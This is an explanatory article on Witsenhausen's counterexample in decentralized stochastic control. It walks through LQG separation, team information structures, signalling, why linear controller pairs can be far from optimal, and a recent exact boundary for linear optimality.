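# Witsenhausen's counterexample: can linear or simple controllers be trusted when AI agents know different things?

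## What does control theory guarantee for a single controller?

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to steer systems that change over time, such as aircraft, furnaces or economies, by measuring them and acting on the measurements. Stochastic control is the part that deals with random disturbances and unreliable sensors. Its best-known theorem gives conditions under which a very simple rule is also the best possible one. Engineers value simple rules because they can compute them quickly and check them.

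The theorem covers a single decision-maker, but many systems have more than one. *Information Structures, the Witsenhausen Counterexample, and Communicating Using Actions*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of two agents that take turns pushing the same pendulum and both want it at the centre. One sees exactly where the pendulum is but can only push weakly. The other can push as hard as it likes but sees the pendulum's location only imprecisely. Two AI agents that adjust the same machine using different logs are in a similar situation. Their designer would like to give each a simple rule and have some guarantee of how well the pair will perform. How much of the theorem carries over to two agents depends on the assumptions its proof relies on.

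### The problem and its solution

Suppose a heating system acts once an hour to hold a room at a target temperature. Its *state* xₜ is the number of degrees by which the room is too warm at hour t, negative if the room is too cold. The *action* uₜ is the number of degrees of heating or cooling applied. The *observation* yₜ is the thermometer reading, counted from the target. There is *noise* in two places: the weather shifts the temperature by a random amount wₜ, and the thermometer errs by a random amount vₜ. So

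xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ

yₜ = xₜ + vₜ

A *controller*, or policy, is a rule that turns what an agent has observed into an action. A *linear* controller multiplies the observation by a fixed number, its gain, or takes a fixed weighted sum if there are several observations. An *affine* controller also adds a constant. The designer wants the controller with the lowest *quadratic cost*, here the long-run average of xₜ² + uₜ². A two-degree error counts four times as much as a one-degree error, and heating also adds to the cost. If the equations are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian (bell-curve), this is an LQG problem.

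For an LQG problem with one controller that remembers everything it has seen and done, the best controller of any kind is linear. Stanford's lecture slides *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009) give the optimal action as uₜ = K x̂ₜ, where x̂ₜ is the conditional mean of the state, its average value given all the readings so far, and K is the gain that a controller would use if it could measure the state exactly.

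The *Kalman filter* computes x̂ₜ. *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem* (Athans, 1972) describes it as two alternating cycles. The filter first predicts the next state from the old estimate and the action just taken, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new reading.

If every noise term in the heating example has variance 1, the standard formulas converge to K = −0.618 and a filter that adjusts its estimate by 0.618 times the difference between each reading and its predicted value. The two numbers have the same size only because the example sets every weight and variance to 1. Suppose the controller estimates that the temperature is 2 degrees too high. It cools by 1.24 degrees and predicts that the temperature will be 0.76 degrees too high. If the thermometer then shows 1.76, one degree above the prediction, the estimate becomes 1.38 and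 the controller cools by another 0.85 degrees. Each action is a weighted sum of all readings so far, with each reading weighted about a seventh as much as the next.

The average cost under this controller is about 2.24 per hour. With a perfect thermometer it would be 1.62, so not knowing the temperature exactly adds about 0.62.

### Why a linear controller is enough

One half of the explanation is that when the state and the noise both follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves), the best estimate of the state is a fixed multiple of the reading. With a state of variance 4 and noise of variance 1, the multiple is 4/(4+1), or 0.8, whatever the thermometer shows. Other distributions do not have this property. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) considers a state that is equally likely to be +a or −a, with the same unit noise. The best estimate from a reading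 y is then a·tanh(ay), an S-shaped curve that flattens out near the two possible values.

The other half is that the action cancels out of the estimation error. The filter predicts x̂ₜ + uₜ for the next hour, and the true state will be xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, so the error is (xₜ − x̂ₜ) + wₜ, which does not contain uₜ. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the known control term also cancels in the general case because it enters both the physical system and the filter.

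The controller's actions therefore cannot affect how accurate its later estimates are, so it has no reason to run experiments on the room. The expected value of xₜ², given the readings, equals x̂ₜ² plus the variance of the estimation error, which the controller cannot change. It only has to minimise the cost of a fully informed controller, with x̂ₜ in place of xₜ, so the gain does not depend on how noisy the sensors are. The filter, in turn, does not depend on the cost. Athans points out that the designer can even compute the error variance before any measurements arrive.

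The cancellation shows that the action drops out of the error formula, but not that every controller has equally good information to estimate from. A nonlinear controller might conceivably extract more from the data. A number of early authors missed this gap, and Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, call it a common mistake to assume this possibility away. Closing the gap is difficult in continuous time but easy in discrete time. The heating controller can subtract the sum of its own past actions from each reading, which leaves the reading the room would have given without any control. These adjusted readings are the same under every controller, so no controller has more information than another.

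The subtraction works only if the controller knows its own past inputs. Gupta and Murray, in *Lecture Summary*, identify access to all previous inputs and measurements as an implicit assumption of classical LQG theory, and warn that the problem may become extremely difficult without it. If one person heats a room using readings that the next person never saw, the next person cannot do the subtraction.

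The other assumptions matter too, even for one controller with perfect memory. Rotkowitz (2008), in *On Information Structures, Convexity, and Linear Optimality*, cites an example in which a nonlinear controller beats every linear one because the cost measures the worst peak instead of an average square. *Bilinear* observations, in which the reading contains a product of state and action, also invalidate the result. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) proves that both the two-part design and linear controllers in general are suboptimal in that case. The theorem also guarantees the best controller only for the equations the designer wrote down, and real systems are rarely linear. Athans recommends linearising them anyway, but warns that careless questions put to the mathematics will get "precise but stupid answers".

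### Separation and certainty equivalence

*Separation* means solving a control problem in two independent parts, first estimating the state and then acting on the estimate. *Certainty equivalence* is stricter because it also requires the controller to treat the estimate exactly as it would treat the true state. For example, the best heating controller for some problem might estimate the temperature and then, because the estimate is uncertain, apply half the heat it would apply with a perfect thermometer. This controller satisfies separation but not certainty equivalence.

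Separation and certainty equivalence both hold in the LQG problem, which is why many writers use the terms interchangeably. Athans considered them essentially the same thing, called separation in control engineering and certainty equivalence in economics, except that the separation theorem also supplies the filter that produces the estimate. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, distinguish them, treating certainty equivalence as a special case of separation. They also note that separation still holds in linear-quadratic problems when the noise is not Gaussian. The estimate is then no longer linear in the readings, so separation alone does not make a controller linear.

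### Teams, and who knows what

A *team* is a group of agents who share one cost but have different information. Because the cost is shared, no agent has an interest in misleading another, and all the difficulty comes from the *information structure*, which is who knows what, and when. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) lists structures that range from complete sharing, through sharing after a fixed delay, to no sharing at all. It treats the single controller with perfect memory as a special case, a team of one.

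Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, follow Witsenhausen in treating each action as the work of a separate agent that acts only once. On this view, a single controller that remembers its earlier readings is sharing them with the agents that act later. If it forgets them, it is a team whose later members lack information that earlier members had. Yüksel and Saldi classify information structures as follows.

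- In a *classical* structure, each agent knows everything that the agents before it knew. On a hospital ward, this is the nurse who starts a shift with the complete chart, every earlier measurement and dose included.
- In a *partially nested* structure, any agent whose information is affected by another's action also knows what that other agent knew. A cook salts the soup and tells the cook who finishes it what she had tasted; the pastry cook, whose work the salt never touches, hears nothing.
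- A *nonclassical* structure is one that is not partially nested. Someone in the cellar reads the boiler gauge and turns a valve, and someone upstairs has only the feel of the tap water to go on.

Papers use these terms slightly differently. Witsenhausen's 1968 paper divides information patterns into classical ones and all others, and partially nested structures would fall in the second group. *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (2026) defines a stricter form of partial nesting, in which the later agent must know the earlier agent's action as well as its information. This differs little from the ordinary form when the agents' rules are public and deterministic, because anyone who knows the earlier agent's information and rule can work out its action.

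Yu-Chi Ho and K. C. Chu proved in 1972 that LQG teams with partially nested information still have linear optimal controllers. That guarantee does not extend to teams with nonclassical information, such as Witsenhausen's two-step problem, where the optimal controllers are nonlinear for some parameter values. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, attribute the problem's nonclassical structure to the first action affecting the second observation while the first controller's information stays private.

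When agents have private information, one may choose an action partly to inform another, which is called *signalling*. The weak agent at the pendulum cannot push it to the centre, but it can nudge it to the nearest of a few positions agreed in advance, spaced widely enough for the other agent to distinguish them through the blur. The weak agent thus moves the pendulum and sends a message with the same nudge. A single controller with perfect memory has nobody to signal to. For the same reason, according to the encyclopedia entry, adding communication links to a team with classical information does not improve its best achievable performance.

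A team's set of controllers can be optimal in two senses. It is *team-optimal* if no other set has a lower cost. It is *person-by-person optimal* if no single agent can lower the cost by changing only its own controller, which is the same as a Nash equilibrium in game theory. For example, if two colleagues keep meeting at the worse of two cafés, their choice is person-by-person optimal because either would eat alone by switching, but it isn't team-optimal because they would do better by switching together.

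Under suitable smoothness conditions, the two notions coincide in teams where the cost is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips) and no agent's action affects what another observes, a result that goes back to the economist Roy Radner. In general they need not coincide, and linear controllers are an example. Witsenhausen proved that if one agent in his problem uses an affine controller, the other's best reply is affine too. Ho stresses in a 2008 review of the problem that the best linear pair is therefore person-by-person optimal, and that a nonlinear pair can still beat it. A designer who tested the agents one at a time would therefore find no way to improve the linear pair.

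### What "trust" could mean

People who ask whether they can trust a simple controller may want different guarantees. A *performance guarantee* means that no other controller achieves a much lower cost. The LQG theorem gives the strongest version of this guarantee. In the heating example, no controller, however elaborate, gets the average cost below 2.24.

A *stability guarantee* is a claim that a system run by given, fixed controllers stays within bounds. It is weaker than a guarantee of optimality and often much easier to meet. Gaussian noise can push the temperature past any fixed limit, so the bound has to be on its variance. If the controller in the heating example keeps the same filter but uses a gain of −1.5 instead of −0.618, it overcorrects every hour. The variance stays bounded, as it does for any gain between 0 and −2, but the average cost rises to about 4.95, more than double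 the optimum. A stable controller can therefore be a poor choice. Finding a nonlinear controller with a lower cost also does not make a stable linear one unstable.

A *behavioural prediction* is a claim about which controllers agents will adopt when trained or optimised. A theorem about optimal controllers can settle such a claim only with the further premise that training finds the optimum. This premise is fairly mild for the heating system, where the best controller is linear and any procedure that reliably finds the optimum will produce a controller that behaves like it. The premise is much stronger for a team. Agents that improve one at a time can get stuck at a person-by-person optimal set of controllers, like the colleagues in the wrong café, so a proof that the best pair of controllers uses signalling is not by itself evidence that trained agents will signal.

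## What did Witsenhausen prove, and how does the nonlinear pair win?

Some engineers once conjectured that linear controllers were best for every LQG problem, not just for those with a single controller that remembers everything. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a counterexample in which two controllers act once each. As far as he could tell, no counterexample has fewer variables.

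### The problem

A dock worker and a crane operator who have to lift a crate in fog face a version of Witsenhausen's problem. The crate stands on a rail, x₀ metres from the centre. The worker sees its exact position and can push it along the rail, but pushing is heavily penalised. The operator then lowers a hook to where the crate seems to be. Moving the hook carries no penalty, but the fog shifts the operator's view by a random amount v, and a miss is heavily penalised. The two can agree on their rules beforehand but cannot talk during the job.

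The worker is controller 1, whose action u₁ is the push. The operator is controller 2, whose action u₂ is the position of the hook.

x₁ = x₀ + u₁ (where the crate ends up)

y = x₁ + v (where the operator sees it)

x₂ = x₁ − u₂ (how far the hook misses)

cost = the average of k²u₁² + x₂²

Controller 1 knows only x₀ and controller 2 knows only y. The starting position x₀ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the noise v is Gaussian with variance 1. The two numbers left to vary are k and σ. A larger k penalizes pushing more heavily relative to missing, and a larger σ spreads the starting positions more widely relative to the noise.

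If controller 2 also knew x₀, controller 1 could leave the crate alone and controller 2 could set u₂ = x₀, so the hook would land exactly on target. Both rules would be linear, and the cost would be zero because there would be no push and no miss. All of the cost in Witsenhausen's problem therefore comes from what controller 2 does not know. Ho describes the trade-off as between a costly control with perfect information and a free control with noisy information.

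Once controller 1's rule is fixed, controller 2 has an ordinary estimation task, and its best action is the conditional mean of x₁ given y. The designer therefore only has to choose controller 1's rule, which is easier to describe by the position it produces, x₁ = f(x₀), than by the push. The total cost is the push cost, which is k² times the average squared push, plus the miss cost, which is the average squared error of the best estimate of x₁.

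Researchers usually compare solutions using the case k = 0.2 and σ = 5. The penalty for a push of 5 metres is then 0.04 × 25 = 1, the same as for a miss of 1 metre.

### The best linear pair costs 0.96

Let controller 1 multiply the starting position by a gain λ, so that x₁ = λx₀. The push is (λ − 1)x₀, which gives a push cost of k²σ²(1 − λ)². The new position is Gaussian with variance λ²σ². By the standard formula for estimating a Gaussian quantity in unit noise, controller 2 should multiply y by λ²σ²/(1 + λ²σ²), and the miss cost equals that same number. In the standard case k²σ² = 1, so the total is

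J(λ) = (1 − λ)² + 25λ²/(1 + 25λ²).

Leaving the crate alone (λ = 1) costs 25/26, or about 0.962. Pushing it all the way to the centre (λ = 0) costs 1. To find the minimum, set the derivative to zero:

(1 − λ)(1 + 25λ²)² = 25λ.

This equation has three solutions between 0 and 1. Two of them satisfy λ(1 − λ) = k² = 0.04, which gives

λ = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4k²)), or about 0.042 and 0.958.

For these two gains, λ² = λ − 0.04, so 1 + 25λ² = 25λ. The miss cost is then 1 − 0.04/λ, which equals λ. The total is (1 − λ)² + λ = 1 − λ(1 − λ) = 1 − k², so both gains cost exactly 0.96. The third solution, λ ≈ 0.303, is the local maximum between them, where the cost is about 1.18.

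With a gain of 0.958, the worker hardly touches the crate, and nearly all of the cost comes from misses. With a gain of 0.042, the worker pushes it almost to the centre, at a push cost of 0.918, and the operator can hardly miss. Witsenhausen showed that for any k below ½, the best gain jumps from a small value to a large one as σ passes 1/k. The two gains tie in the standard case because k = 0.2, σ = 5 lies exactly on this jump. Adding a constant to either rule does not lower the cost.

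### Two marks on the rail

Witsenhausen's nonlinear rule sends the crate to +5 if it starts on the positive side and to −5 if it starts on the negative side. The operator (Controller 2) then only has to tell which of these two positions the crate is in. The operator's best estimate is 5·tanh(5y), which is practically +5 or −5 unless y is very close to zero.

The push cost is 0.04 times the average of (|x₀| − 5)². The average of |x₀| is σ√(2/π), or 3.989, so

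push cost = 0.04 × (25 − 10 × 3.989 + 25) = 2(1 − √(2/π)) ≈ 0.4042.

Misses add almost nothing to the total cost. The operator confuses the marks only when the operator's view is off by more than five standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in ten million. Lu and Li recomputed the total cost as 0.40425320, so misses contribute about 0.00002. The nonlinear pair's total cost is less than half that of the best linear pair.

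Witsenhausen proved that, for some values of k and σ, the optimal cost is lower than any affine pair can achieve. To show this, he kept kσ = 1 and let k shrink towards zero. The best linear cost, 1 − k², then rises to 1, while the cost of the two-level rule approaches 0.4042.

The two-level rule beats the linear pair in some cases and loses in others. Suppose the crate starts at 3 and the fog adds 0.7 to the position the operator sees. Under the two-level rule, the worker pushes the crate 2 metres to 5, at a cost of 0.16. The operator sees it at 5.7 and lowers the hook at 5, exactly on target. Under the linear pair with gain 0.958, the worker moves the crate to 2.87 and the operator aims at 3.43, for a total cost of about 0.30. If the crate starts at 0.1 with the same fog, the two-level rule requires a push of 4.9 metres and costs 0.96, while the linear pair costs about 0.44. The two-level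 rule still has the lower average cost because starting positions that close to the centre are uncommon.

The marks at ±5 are also further out than they need to be. The positive starting positions average 3.99, and the average squared distance from them to their mark is smallest when the mark is at that average. Moving the marks to ±3.99 lowers the push cost to 1 − 2/π, or 0.363. The operator confuses the closer marks more often, about once in 30,000 attempts, which raises the miss cost to about 0.0016. *Learning Approaches to the Witsenhausen Counterexample From a View of Potential Games*, by Li, Marden and Shamma, lists the total as 0.365015.

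### Why a linear rule cannot do the same

The operator needs to know where the crate is now. If the worker has put it in one of two places, that is much easier to work out than where it started. The worker's push removes detail that the fog would have hidden anyway and keeps one bit, the crate's side of the rail. This is signalling, with the crate's position as the message.

A linear rule can only stretch or shrink the whole range of positions, so a bell curve stays a bell curve, with no gaps. If the worker stretches the range, every position still has close neighbours that look the same through the noise, and the miss cost rises towards 1, the variance of the noise. Shrinking the range helps only once nearly all the positions lie within about the width of the noise. To bring the miss cost down to 0.5 in the standard case, the worker has to shrink the standard deviation from 5 to 1. The pushing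 cost is then 0.64 and the total is 1.14, which is worse than doing nothing.

The crate's position has variance 25 whether the controller leaves it on its original bell curve or moves it to ±5. Leaving it alone incurs no movement penalty but an estimation penalty of 0.962, while moving it to ±5 incurs a movement penalty of 0.404 and almost no estimation penalty.

The same opposition holds generally. Wu and Verdú, in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, restate the problem as a choice of distribution for x₁. The total cost is then the push cost plus the error of estimating x₁ through the noise. The push cost is k² times a squared *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average squared movement that turns the starting distribution into the chosen one. From a Gaussian start, a linear rule can produce only a Gaussian. Among all distributions with a given variance, a Gaussian takes the least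 average squared movement to reach from that start, but it is also the hardest to estimate.

Witsenhausen had already shown that the miss cost equals 1 − I, a formula that makes the advantage of gaps easy to see. Here I is the *Fisher information* of y, the average squared slope of the logarithm of y's probability density, and it is large when the density has steep sides. When the crate stays where it is, y follows one broad bell curve of variance 26, so I is 1/26 and the miss cost is 25/26. With marks at ±5, y follows two narrow bell curves of variance 1 that hardly overlap. Each curve alone would have I = 1, and the pair has nearly the same I, so the miss cost is close to zero.

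### More marks, and a gap without limit

Two marks are enough only when the crate never starts very far from both. If k stays at 0.2 but σ is 20, the best linear pair costs just under 1, because the worker can still leave the crate alone. A two-level rule costs at least 5.8, because the worker has to push the crate a long way from most starting positions.

The remedy is to add marks. The worker pushes the crate to the nearest multiple of 7 metres, and the operator lowers the hook at the multiple nearest to where the crate appears. The push is never longer than 3.5 metres, wherever the crate starts. The average squared push is about 7²/12, which gives a push cost of 0.163. The operator picks the wrong mark when the fog shifts the view by more than 3.5 metres, about once in 2,100 attempts, and then misses by 7 metres. These misses add 0.023, for a total of about 0.186. The total is the same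 for σ = 5, where this rule beats both two-level rules. Computer searches have since found rules that lower the total for σ = 5 to about 0.167.

Rounding to marks in this way is called *quantising*. Its cost depends on the distance between marks, which the designer chooses, and hardly at all on how far the starting positions spread. A linear rule can make the crate easy to locate only by squeezing the whole range towards the centre, and the cost of doing that grows with the spread.

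Sanjoy Mitter and Anant Sahai used this difference in 1999 to show that a linear pair can be worse than a nonlinear one by an arbitrarily large factor. One family of examples has k = 1/n², σ = n² and marks at every multiple of n. As n grows, pushing is penalized less and the starting positions spread out in proportion, so kσ stays at 1. For n of 2 or more, the best linear cost is 1 − k² = 1 − 1/n⁴, which tends to 1 as n grows.

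The quantising pair's cost tends to zero as n grows. The worker pushes the crate at most n/2, so the push cost is at most (1/n⁴)(n²/4) = 1/(4n²). The operator picks the wrong mark only if the noise v satisfies |v| > n/2. The resulting error is at most |v| + n/2, which is then less than 2|v|. Because the cost uses the squared error, the miss cost is at most four times the part of the noise variance that comes from values beyond n/2. For Gaussian noise, that part shrinks to zero very quickly.

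| n | k | σ | Best linear cost | Quantising cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0625 | 16 | 0.996 | 0.733 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 36 | 0.999 | 0.100 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.0156 | 64 | 1.000 | 0.0054 | 190 |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 100 | 1.000 | 0.0009 | 1,100 |

At n = 4 the marks are so close together that the operator confuses them about once in 22 attempts, and quantising gains little. The ratio climbs steeply at larger n. Wu and Verdú state that, with k = 1/σ, the best linear cost divided by the optimal cost tends to infinity as σ grows.

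This is a worst case over parameters, so it rules out a general guarantee that a linear pair will always come within, say, a factor of ten of the optimum. It doesn't show how large the gap is in a particular system. In the standard case, the linear cost is less than six times the best known cost.

The gap does not depend on the occasional very large values of Gaussian noise. In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, Grover and Sahai (2010) studied one variant in which the noise has a fixed maximum size and another in which an adversary picks the disturbances within set limits. Quantising rules beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor in both. Bounded noise makes the marks easier to use, because the operator never confuses marks more than twice the maximum error apart.

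### Why improving one agent at a time never finds the better pair

The linear pair, with a gain of 0.958 for both controllers, is person-by-person optimal, which means an engineer can't improve it by changing only one controller.

With controller 1 fixed, x₁ and y are jointly Gaussian, so controller 2's best reply is a fixed multiple of y.

With controller 2 fixed at u₂ = μy, the expected squared miss for a crate at x₁ is (1 − μ)²x₁² + μ². For each starting position x₀, controller 1 therefore has to minimise

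k²(x₁ − x₀)² + (1 − μ)²x₁².

This is a quadratic in x₁ with a single minimum, at x₁ = k²x₀/(k² + (1 − μ)²). The best reply is again a fixed multiple of x₀, and when μ = 0.958 the multiple is also 0.958. The minimum is taken over every possible x₁ for each x₀, so the result covers nonlinear rules too. The pair with gain 0.042 passes the same test.

The marks don't help the worker if the operator ignores them. An operator with a fixed gain of 0.958 always aims at 95.8% of the crate's apparent position, so parking the crate at ±5 only adds to the pushing. The result is far worse if the operator expects the crate to be at a mark but the worker hasn't moved it to one, because the hook comes down at +5 or −5 wherever the crate really is. The average costs in the standard case are as follows.

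| | Controller 2 multiplies y by 0.958 | Controller 2 uses 5·tanh(5y) |
|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 multiplies x₀ by 0.958 | 0.96 | 9.75 |
| Controller 1 moves the crate to ±5 | 1.37 | 0.404 |

An engineer who starts in the top left cell and changes only one rule raises the cost, whichever rule it is. To reach the bottom right cell, the engineer has to change both. The linear pair would therefore pass every test that changes one rule at a time, even though its cost is more than twice as high as necessary, or a thousand times as high at n = 10.

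The trap depends on the starting pair, because changing one controller alone does improve the two-level pair. If the operator keeps using 5·tanh(5y), the worker can save some effort by leaving the crate slightly short of the mark when it starts inside, and slightly beyond the mark when it starts outside. This gives the flat steps of the worker's rule a slight slope. The best rule that Li and colleagues found numerically also has sloped steps.

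The cost k²u₁² + (x₀ + u₁ − u₂)² is convex in the two actions, but Radner's result does not rule out the trap, because u₁ also changes what controller 2 observes. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) moves that effect into the cost by treating the observations as pure noise, unaffected by anyone's actions, and multiplying the cost by a weight that corrects for this. If the weighted cost is convex in all the actions together, any set of controllers that satisfies the agent-by-agent optimality conditions is optimal for the whole team.

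In Witsenhausen's problem the weight is exp(yx₁ − x₁²/2). The weighted cost is positive but falls toward zero as the push grows in either direction. No convex function has that shape, so this guarantee does not apply either.

### What else the 1968 paper established

Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair exists for every positive k and every starting distribution with finite variance. This rules out the possibility that nonlinear pairs keep getting better without any being best. He also showed that controller 1's optimal rule can be taken to be nondecreasing, so a crate that starts to the right of another need not end up to its left.

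Wu and Verdú later gave a much shorter proof that an optimal rule exists, and showed that it is strictly increasing when the starting state is Gaussian. A rule with flat steps is therefore never exactly optimal in that case, though one with enough steps can come as close to optimal performance as one likes.

Witsenhausen completely solved one version of the problem, in which the crate starts at +σ or −σ with equal probability. Controller 1 should move it to +a or −a, where a depends on k and σ, and controller 2 should use a·tanh(ay). For small k and suitable σ, two plans compete. Controller 1 can bring the two positions close to zero, which leaves little for controller 2 to do, or move them further apart so that controller 2 can almost always distinguish them. Controller 2's rule is nonlinear, but controller 1's is linear under either plan, because the starting positions already have a gap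 between them that scaling can narrow or widen.

He used that solution to find a lower bound on the cost when the starting position is Gaussian. He considered a version in which both controllers are told how far from the centre the crate starts, but only controller 1 is told on which side. The extra information cannot raise the optimal cost, and it leaves the two-position problem to solve at each distance. Averaging the optimal cost of that problem over the Gaussian distribution of distances gives a figure that no pair of controllers can beat in the original problem. Witsenhausen called the bound loose.

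Witsenhausen pointed out that such information patterns arise from limited memory and also in large systems whose stations are far apart or move relative to each other, such as space missions, air traffic and high-speed ground transport. Communication links between stations do not automatically remove the difficulty, because they have delays, noise and running costs. He recommended treating the links as part of the system under control, and the decision about what to send as part of the control policy.

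Witsenhausen did not find the optimal pair for the Gaussian problem or determine for which values of k and σ linear controllers are good enough. He suspected that their failure might be related to the appearance of two competing linear solutions, like the gains of 0.042 and 0.958. The exact boundary that Lu and Li proved in October 2026 shows that linear pairs also lose for many values of k above ½, where there is only one best gain.

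## When exactly is a linear pair optimal?

For more than fifty years after Witsenhausen's paper, no one knew whether a linear pair was ever exactly optimal in the Gaussian problem. Wu and Verdú listed the question as open in 2011. They had shown that for every k below 0.564, a nonlinear pair beats every linear pair once σ is large enough. They had also shown that the best linear pair approaches the optimum as σ goes to zero, but not that it ever reaches it. Lu and Li answered the question in October 2026 with a curve that divides all values of k and σ into two regions.

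### The boundary

If σ is at most ½, a linear pair is optimal for every k. If σ is larger, a linear pair is optimal exactly when k is at least a threshold k_c(σ), given by

k_c(σ) = (2 − q)√(1 − q²),

where q is the only number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1.

For σ = 1, the second equation gives q ≈ 0.3365, so the threshold is 1.6635 × 0.9417, or about 1.57. At that k, the penalty for pushing the crate a metre is about 2.5 times the penalty for missing it by a metre.

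| σ | Threshold k_c | Worker's best gain at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | – |
| 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 0.988 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 0.9996 |

The threshold for k rises steeply just above σ = ½ and then levels off below 2. A linear pair is therefore optimal for every σ if k is at least 2, which means a push is penalized at least four times as heavily as a miss of the same length. In the standard case (σ = 5, k = 0.2), k would have to rise to 1.98, which would multiply the penalty for pushing by 98.

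On or above the threshold, the worker's gain α is the only solution between 0 and 1 of

k²(1 − α) = α/(1 + α²σ²)²,

and the operator's gain is again α²σ²/(1 + α²σ²). This is the general form of the equation that had three solutions in the standard case. It is a quintic, so there is no general formula for α, but a computer finds it easily. With σ = 1 and k = 2, the worker's gain is 0.933, the operator's is 0.466 and the cost is 0.483. No other pair of rules, however elaborate, can get below that.

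The worker doesn't achieve much in this example, since leaving the crate alone would give a cost of 0.5. At larger σ the optimal linear rule does even less, and it is optimal mainly because pushing has become too heavily penalized to be worthwhile. A linear rule that pushes hard can be optimal only when the starting positions are bunched closely together. With σ = 0.5 and k = 0.2, for example, the best gain is 0.038, so the worker pushes the crate almost to the centre.

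### Why the problem has more than one dip

Lu and Li expanded the proof into detailed derivations with the help of an AI model. The proof starts from Wu and Verdú's restatement of the problem as choosing a distribution for the crate's final position. Wu and Verdú treat the push cost as a transport cost and illustrate this with two bakeries that supply three cafés. The bakeries' output and the cafés' orders are fixed, and the task is to find the cheapest deliveries. In Witsenhausen's problem, the starting positions are the supply and the final positions are the orders.

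For a fixed starting distribution, the transport cost is convex in the chosen distribution and the miss cost is concave. To see why the miss cost is concave, suppose a coin toss decides which of two distributions the crate's final position comes from. An operator who knows the result of the toss can do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the miss cost of the mixture is at least the average of the two separate miss costs. The sum of a convex and a concave function can have several local minima, and one may be much lower than another, so the lowest is harder to find than it would normally be for a convex function.

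At the best linear pairs, a small adjustment leaves the cost unchanged to first order. Wu and Verdú warned that, for this reason, a proof based on small adjustments could not show that linear rules are suboptimal. Lu and Li instead used a large adjustment that affects very few crates.

### A mark far from the centre

Suppose the worker's optimal rule approaches a fixed gain α for crates that start very far out. Lu and Li change the rule only for crates that start beyond some large distance T. The worker now sends all of these crates to a single mark at cT, with c a little above 1, and the operator aims at the mark whenever the crate appears close to it.

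This saves money if the push to the mark is short enough. Under the old rule, a crate that starts at T costs about k²(1 − α)T², counting both the push and the miss. A bell curve falls so fast that nearly all the crates beyond T start only just beyond it. The new push is therefore about (c − 1)T long, and the operator almost never misses. The new rule is cheaper for these crates if

(c − 1)² < 1 − α.

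The mark also has to be far enough out that the operator rarely takes another crate for one at the mark. A crate that started nearer the centre can appear near the mark if the fog error is large, and the operator then misses badly. As T grows, these mistakes become negligible compared with the savings if

c² > α² + 1/σ².

Some value of c meets both conditions whenever √(α² + 1/σ²) is less than 1 + √(1 − α). The altered pair then beats a pair that was supposed to be optimal, which is a contradiction. An optimal rule can therefore settle down to a gain α only if

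√(α² + 1/σ²) ≥ 1 + √(1 − α).

In the standard case, the linear rule with gain 0.958 fails this test. The left side is 0.98 and the right side is 1.20, so a mark at 1.1T lowers the cost once T is large enough.

The same inequality explains why σ = ½ is special. If σ is ½ or less, 1/σ is at least 2, so the mark would have to lie beyond 2T to avoid confusion. Pushing a crate from T to beyond 2T takes more effort than pushing it back to the centre, where the operator could find it anyway.

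### When no other rule can be cheaper

The argument about distant marks shows where linear rules fail. To show that they are optimal everywhere else, Lu and Li had to compare the linear pair with every possible distribution of final positions.

Start with a linear pair whose gain solves the gain equation, and write V = α²σ² for the variance of the crate's final position. Now let the worker use some other rule. Let D be the average squared distance between where this rule puts the crate and where the linear rule would have put it. If the operator doesn't adapt, the total cost rises by exactly

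(k² + 1/(1 + V)²) × D.

The operator can win some of this back by switching to the best estimate for the new distribution. Lu and Li prove that the saving is at most

(1 + √(V/(1 + V)))² × D.

The saving has a limit because the noise blurs the new distribution, bringing it closer to a bell curve. The exact factor comes from adding the noise gradually and tracking how quickly the distribution's difference from a bell curve shrinks.

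If the first factor is at least as large as the second, no change of rule can lower the total cost, so the linear pair is optimal. The second factor is always less than 4, so k² = 4 is enough for any σ, and the threshold for k never exceeds 2. For σ = 1 at the threshold, both factors are 2.77. In the standard case, the first is 0.04 and the second is 3.9.

The condition that rules out linear optimality and the one that guarantees it leave no gap here, though such conditions usually do. Once α satisfies the gain equation, comparing the two factors reduces algebraically to the inequality about distant marks. That inequality holds when α is at least 1 − q², which the gain equation turns into k ≥ k_c(σ). When k = k_c(σ), the linear pair is still the only optimal one.

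### Below the boundary, the best rule never settles

Below the boundary, every optimal rule for the worker is nonlinear and more complicated than a staircase. The worker's gain at a given starting position is the crate's final position divided by its starting position. A linear rule has constant gain, but the gain of an optimal rule below the boundary keeps swinging between a lower and a higher value, however far out the crate starts. If the gain settled at a limit, that limit would have to satisfy both the gain equation and the inequality about distant marks, and below the boundary no number satisfies both.

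Rounding to the nearest multiple of 7 metres doesn't produce such swings, because the ratio is within half a percent of 1 for a crate that starts 700 metres out. The ratio keeps swinging only if the rule's departures from a straight line grow in proportion to the distance.

In Lu and Li's terms, the optimal rule is not *tame*. Tame functions belong to systems in which every definable set of numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals. They include polynomials, roots, exponentials, logarithms and any finite combination of these. A tame function can switch between rising and falling only finitely many times, so if the ratio were tame, it would eventually settle.

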